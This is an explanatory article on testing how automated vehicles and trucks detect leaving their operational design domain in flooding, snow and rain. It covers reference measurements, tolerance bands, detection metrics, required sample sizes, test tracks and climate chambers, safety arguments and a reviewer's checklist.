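Waymo could keep most of the city in service by closing only the places that usually flood, such as underpasses and streets beside creeks. But a blocked drain can flood a street that has never flooded before, and a car that can't reliably judge the water's depth would have no protection there. Closing a smaller area therefore makes the fleet rely more on its cars' ability to recognize floodwater, which the closure was supposed to replace.

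A pause also needs lead time. Staff must notice the forecast and decide, and cars must finish their trips and then reach a depot on higher ground. If these steps take 10, 15 and 20 minutes, the forecast has to arrive at least 45 minutes before the water. The events of 18 November show a missed exit from the operational design domain under this arrangement, in which a delay by the company's operations centre in detecting the exit applies to every car on the road.

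Reopening is harder for a fleet that has parked every car. Waymo's vehicles normally share their weather measurements, but parked cars provide no data on street conditions. The company has to rely on city closures, cameras and rain gauges, or send out cars with specialists to check the streets.

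## Testing whether boundary detection works

To test an ODD monitor, engineers compare its reports with a reference answer, an independent record of when the vehicle really left its ODD.

### The reference answer

Surveyors can measure a highway exit's position once, to within a few centimetres. A test car with a precise satellite receiver then records when it passes that point. If the survey and the receiver are each off by 10 centimetres, the recorded time at 30 metres per second is off by less than a hundredth of a second. The testers still have to choose which point counts as the exit, since the start of the exit lane and the end of the ramp can be 600 metres apart.

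Testers cannot survey the onset of snow, so they need an agreed instrument or a panel of people to decide when it begins. Airports face the same problem because aircraft need de-icing as soon as snow falls. *Identifying Precipitation Types and Intensity Changes*, from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, gives criteria for finding the start and end of snowfall in video recorded beside new weather sensors. If the target in front of the camera is dry, snow begins when several opaque flakes lie on it. If the target is wet, reviewers also check whether the wider view has become less clear. Snow ends when the video shows no more falling streaks and no further accumulation.

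A panel that follows such rules can determine when the first flakes fell. If the ODD ends at a visibility of 1 kilometre, testers also need an instrument that measures visibility. The ODD determines whether the panel's judgement or the instrument's reading is the reference that applies.

Each kind of reference has its own errors. According to a 2018 guide from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), trained human observers are the only way to observe every form of weather, and no single sensor classifies them all. But more than 900 automatic stations have replaced most observers in the United States (Landolt, Lave and colleagues, 2019, *The impacts of automation on present weather–type observing capabilities*). The Dutch weather service KNMI finds that its automatic sensor generally works well but has difficulty near 0 °C, especially with mixtures of rain and snow, which is how many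 snowfalls begin.

Measuring the weather away from the car adds a further error. Reeves, in *The Uncertainty of Precipitation-Type Observations and Its Effect on the Validation*, separates the bias of an instrument or observer from the variation between places and moments. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign*, which describes a British sensor-testing programme, reports that the weather can vary widely even within a small test site. A reference instrument should therefore travel with the test car or close behind it. It makes sense to measure visibility with the instrument and have people decide from video whether the precipitation is snow.

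### Scoring the disputed zone

Suppose an ODD requires a visibility of at least 1 kilometre while snow is falling, and two reference instruments mounted side by side differ by up to 20 per cent. At a measured 950 metres, testers cannot tell whether the car is inside the ODD. They can handle this with a tolerance band, here from 0.8 to 1.25 kilometres, within which they count neither "inside" nor "outside" as an error by the detection system.

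The table shows invented results for 200 drives.

| Reference visibility | Drives | Monitor reports an exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 km | 80 | 78 | 2 missed exits (2.5%) |
| 0.8 to 1 km | 20 | 13 | Borderline |
| 1 to 1.25 km | 20 | 9 | Borderline |
| Above 1.25 km | 80 | 2 | 2 false exits (2.5%) |

With a single cutoff at 1 kilometre instead of a band, the same monitor would have missed 9 of 100 exits and reported 11 false ones. Some of those extra errors come from the reference instruments, but the test cannot identify which ones.

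A developer can also hide failures by making the band wide enough to contain every error. Testers should therefore set its width before the test, based on the measured disagreement between instruments or people, and publish the share of drives that fall inside the band.

Borderline drives are still useful for testing the monitor. In the table, it reports an exit on 45 per cent of drives just above the visibility limit and 65 per cent just below it, so it responds to visibility. If the share were the same on both sides, or fell as the snow thickened, something would be wrong. Testers can also replay a borderline recording with slightly altered brightness and check that the monitor's output stays the same.

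Onset times also need a band. Suppose three reviewers of a video place the start of snowfall at 14:02, 14:06 and 14:11. A report at 13:50 is false, one at 14:20 is at least nine minutes late, and one at 14:05 is neither false nor late. Testers can give the delay from both the earliest and the latest of the three times. Similarly, *Automated Precipitation Detection and Typing in Winter*, a two-year comparison of four sensors with human observers, matched each observation with sensor readings from a window of time around it, because people and instruments respond at different speeds.

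### What to measure

Four measures together describe how well a monitor detects exits.

| Measure | Definition | What it hides on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-exit rate | Missed exits divided by true exits | How late the detected exits were |
| False-exit rate | False exits per 1,000 km driven inside the ODD | Whether they occur in dangerous places |
| Detection delay | Time from the true exit to the report, given as a distribution | Missed exits, which have no delay |
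| Distance outside the ODD | Distance driven between each true exit and the report, or until the conditions end or the drive stops | Whether it comes from many short stretches or a few long ones |

The first measure needs a deadline. Without one, a monitor that takes 20 minutes to report snow could still get a perfect score. Testers can take the deadline from the maker's own lead-distance calculation. If it allows 34 seconds for detection, they should count any later report as late, and they should set a second, longer limit after which a report counts as missed.

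An average delay can hide the dangerous cases. If a monitor reports 95 of 100 snow onsets after 10 seconds and the other five after five minutes, the average delay is 24.5 seconds and the median is 10 seconds. But in each of the five late cases, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 9 kilometres in snow before the monitor reports it. The 99th percentile, here 300 seconds, shows these long delays.

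Distance driven outside the ODD also includes departures that the monitor misses. If a monitor detects 97 snow onsets after 10 seconds each and misses three, and the car drives 20 kilometres in snow after each missed one, the total distance outside the ODD is 89 kilometres. Two thirds of that comes from the three missed onsets, although the average delay for the detected ones is 10 seconds. A car that slows down on early evidence also rightly scores better on this measure.

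Developers often report the share of camera frames that a network classifies correctly, and this figure can rank two monitors in the wrong order. Suppose both monitors process the same 100 hours of driving:

- Monitor A is wrong on 1 per cent of frames, scattered at random. A majority vote over each second removes practically all of these errors.
- Monitor B is wrong on only 0.5 per cent of frames, but they are the first 30 minutes of the only snowfall. At 30 metres per second, the car drives 54 kilometres outside its ODD.

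Monitor B is far worse than the other monitor despite its higher accuracy (99.5 per cent against 99). Testers therefore have to count events such as snow onsets and highway exits.

### How many snowfalls a test needs

Suppose a maker wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of snow onsets. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of detecting n independent onsets without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. The test needs enough onsets to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

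n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07

So the monitor must detect 299 onsets in a row. If it misses one, the maker needs a larger sample to make the claim. The maker has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding drives until the result looks good reduces the confidence below 95 per cent.

| Misses allowed | Onsets needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
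|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A monitor that is twice as good as the claim requires therefore fails the smallest test more than 75% of the time. To pass reliably, the monitor must be much better than the claim requires, or the test must be much larger.

The onsets must also be independent. Cars that drive into the same squall meet the same kind of snow at the same temperature, so if one monitor misses the onset, the others probably will too. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cars per storm and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 cars per storm and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, and the test needs about 1,435 onsets from 72 storms.

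Snow onsets are scarce because each snowfall begins only once in any one place. In a city with 20 snowfalls a winter, even a fleet that is always on the road would need 15 winters to encounter 299 separate onsets. Fleets in ten such cities with unrelated weather would need a winter and a half. A private car that drives two hours a day would, on average, be on the road for fewer than two onsets a year.

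Rain is more common, but recording it also takes time. For *Rain Validation*, researchers at the Swedish institute RISE left their instruments outdoors for five days and recorded more than 6,700 minutes, of which 370 were rainy. By their own definition, a minute was rainy if the instrument counted more than 100 drops.

A claim about wet snow at night needs its own 299 onsets, because success in dry snow by day is weak evidence for it. A software update can add to the number, because it can change the monitor's behaviour and the maker has to show that the old results still apply. Encounters with highway exits are much easier to collect. A commuter who passes 20 a day reaches 299 in 15 days, but they are the same 20 exits each time, so the test should cover many different roads.

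### Artificial weather

Since natural snowfalls are scarce, developers also test on closed tracks and in climate chambers, where they control the weather and know when it starts. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine how closely this artificial weather resembles natural weather. They first review measurements at two European test sites, where the actual rainfall rate differed from the rate the operators had set.

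| Site | Rate set (mm/h) | Rate measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoors | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA, outdoors | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA, outdoors | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

If a maker sets the rain at CARISSMA to 25 mm/h to test a limit of 25 mm/h, it would actually test the car at 17.4 mm/h. The monitor might correctly stay silent, and the maker would wrongly record a missed exit. It would be more dangerous to approve cameras for use at 25 mm/h after testing them in this lighter rain.

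The rate alone is not enough either, because the same amount of water can fall as many small drops or a few large ones. Xia and colleagues therefore measured the size and speed of the drops at 45 points in a patch of simulated rain 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They compared each point with natural rain of nearly the same intensity, which they took from about 10,000 natural samples, and gave it a realism score between 0 and 1. The equivalent intensity of a path through the rain is then an average weighted by these scores:

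R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Rᵢ is the intensity at point i and wᵢ its score. If three points have 8, 10 and 14 mm/h and scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the equivalent intensity is 9.8 mm/h, while the plain average is 10.7. The least realistic point counts least.

The researchers also compared lidar readings in the simulated rain with 728 samples from natural rain, and widened the uncertainty where the two disagreed. Their two preferred paths had equivalent intensities of 11.54 and 8.28 mm/h and realism scores of only 0.43 and 0.46. These scores depend on penalties the researchers chose and are not percentages, but even the better paths differed clearly from natural rain. The study covers only one small rain field, and its results do not carry over directly to snow.

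Xia and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a lidar detected fewer points on its target as the artificial rain grew heavier, but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a different nozzle arrangement, which had changed the drops. An engineer who looked only at the rainfall rate might mistakenly conclude that very heavy rain is easier for lidar than moderately heavy rain.

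### What each kind of test can replace

A closed track works well for testing boundaries marked by paint, signs and cones. The crew can move a lane closure, cover a sign or load an outdated map, and repeat the same exit hundreds of times with a driver who can intervene. They can also test the whole sequence, from detection through the transition demand to the stop.

Weather is harder to reproduce on a track. RISE's outdoor rain covered 112 metres of road at 10 mm/h, 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h. A car at 30 metres per second crosses the heaviest rain in less than a second, which is far too short for a monitor that collects evidence for half a minute. In *Weather Characterization*, Palmer and Stowe (2025) measured the artificial weather on a test road in Virginia. Drops that fell only 10 metres were slower than natural rain, and the artificial snow varied in density, which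 made it hard to relate measured water content to snow depth. Setting the spray by water pressure also gave more consistent rain than judging it by eye.

Engineers can use a climate chamber to repeat cold, wet and dry conditions in any season. For *Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026), researchers at Ontario Tech University placed a lidar behind a plexiglass window, 6 metres from a snow gun, and recorded how quickly it stopped detecting a target. This happened sooner in dry snow at about −15 °C than in wetter snow at about −5 °C. Doubling the water flow made visibility fall about 38 per cent faster. The setup is useful for testing a sensor-blockage clause because the researchers could watch the window go from clean to fully covered in a ten-minute run.

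Under the microscope, however, the artificial flakes were mostly small spheres that clumped together, unlike the branched crystals of much natural snow. The temperature also drifted between −8 and −2 °C in tests meant to run at −5 °C, because freezing water releases heat. The chamber is only 20.8 metres long, too short to test how far ahead a camera can detect lane markings on a highway. The sensor stood still in almost calm air, whereas snow hits a moving car's sensors at highway speed.

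Another problem with natural snow is that the camera never records the same scene without it. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore tests its method for removing snow from camera data by moving a camera past a printed poster while a snow machine runs. The poster's exact appearance is known, so the method's errors can be measured. The paper also includes recordings from drives through real snowfall, but uses them only for visual comparison.

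Simulation can produce thousands of snow onsets overnight, including rare ones such as a squall at a tunnel exit. But *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) reports that physics-based lidar simulations mainly model flakes in the air and neglect snow that settles on objects and the surroundings. A monitor could therefore pass every simulated test of falling snow and still fail to notice a snow-covered road. Combining real datasets does not easily solve this problem. One study found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50 per cent in heavy snow, but it pooled recordings from different lidar models, so part of the drop may come from the sensors.

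Replaying recorded drives lets developers test each new software version on every past onset of real snow. But the recording is fixed, so if the new software would have slowed down or changed lanes, the replay cannot show what the sensors would have detected next. Repeated tuning on the same recordings also fits the monitor to those particular storms, so developers need to set some recordings aside for the final test. If the car saved data only when its monitor reported snow, the archive contains none of the onsets the monitor missed.

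A reasonable plan uses simulation, test tracks and chambers to find failures, and real snowfalls to estimate how often they happen. One convincing failure in a chamber is enough reason to revise the detector, but 10,000 simulated successes do not replace the 299 real onsets of snow.

### A safety argument for a truck that must avoid heavy snow

Test results need to fit into an argument that the vehicle is safe, and UN Regulation No. 185 now makes that argument central to approval. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba et al., accepted for a September 2026 conference) works through such an argument for the automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

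| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| G1 | The truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD |
| G1.1 | The system classifies the values of the ODD's conditions correctly |
| G1.1.1 | It determines the road type correctly |
| G1.1.2 | It determines the snowfall correctly |
| G1.2 | It recognises an ODD exit by comparing the current conditions with the permitted ones |
| G1.3 | When it recognises an exit, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre |

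The general template Loba and colleagues started with covered detecting the exit but lacked G1.3, the claim that the truck would then respond. They added the claim, with a place for evidence, and concluded that such an omission means the template itself needs correcting for later projects. The gap is easy to overlook because different teams often handle detection and response.

Each step in the chain reduces overall reliability. If the truck identifies heavy snow correctly in 99 per cent of cases, recognises in 99 per cent of those that it has left its operational design domain, and responds properly in 99 per cent of the rest, the whole chain works in about 97 per cent of cases. A maker that wants 99 per cent overall needs about 99.7 per cent at each step.

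After release, the maker checks the claims with safety performance indicators, which are measured rates with a limit. For G1.1.2, Loba and colleagues suggest the missed-detection rate for snowfall, and for G1.3 the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that bring the truck to a safe state. If a rate crosses its limit, the maker investigates the cause. If the limit rested on a poor assumption, the maker may adjust the limit. If the truck misses too much heavy snow, the maker may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors, and revise the argument.

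The truck cannot count the snowfalls it missed, so the maker needs an independent source to measure the missed-detection rate, such as roadside weather stations or people who review a random sample of recorded drives. Even then, the maker may be slow to notice that the rate has risen. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and a fleet meets 500 independent onsets of heavy snow in a winter. A true rate of 1 per cent would give five misses on average, so the maker might investigate at ten or more, which would happen by chance in about 3 per cent of winters. If the true rate doubled to 2 per cent, the count would reach ten in only about 54 per cent of winters.

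"Heavy" also needs a definition before anyone can test G1.1.2, because weather scales disagree. Snow that cuts visibility to 700 metres is moderate on the British scale. For American airports, UCAR counts it as heavy, because snow there is heavy if visibility is below five eighths of a mile (about 1 kilometre) or if more than a tenth of an inch of water falls an hour.

Loba and colleagues use the truck to illustrate how an argument grows during development. They give no test data, detection rates or numerical limits, so their work shows which claims a maker has to support but not whether they are true of any truck.

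### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who assesses a claimed ODD limit, whether for an authority, an insurer or the maker itself, can ask:

- Which point on the road or which measured quantity marks the limit, and over what period does the monitor average it?
- What provided the reference answer, and was it independent of the car's own sensors?
- How wide was the tolerance band, and did the testers set it before the test?
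- How many true exits did the test include, from how many storms or locations, and with which software version?
- After what delay did a report count as missed?
- Does the limit match the data on which the learned components depend?
- Has anyone tested the response together with the detection?
- What result would make the maker narrow the ODD, and who would decide?

Field logs can then show whether the limit works in service. Each pattern below justifies a closer look, though none proves a failure.

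| Pattern in the logs | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Late handovers cluster at one exit | Outdated map, or poor positioning there | Survey the exit and compare it with the map |
| No exits on days when weather stations reported snow | The monitor missed the snow, or the feature was off | Whether cars were driving themselves, and their video |
| Drivers often take over at one place before any demand | People notice a boundary that the monitor does not | Recordings from just before each takeover |
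| Exits and returns alternate within minutes | One threshold for both leaving and re-entering | The re-entry rule |
| Exits drop sharply after a software update | Fewer false exits, or more missed ones | Replay of earlier confirmed exits with the new version |
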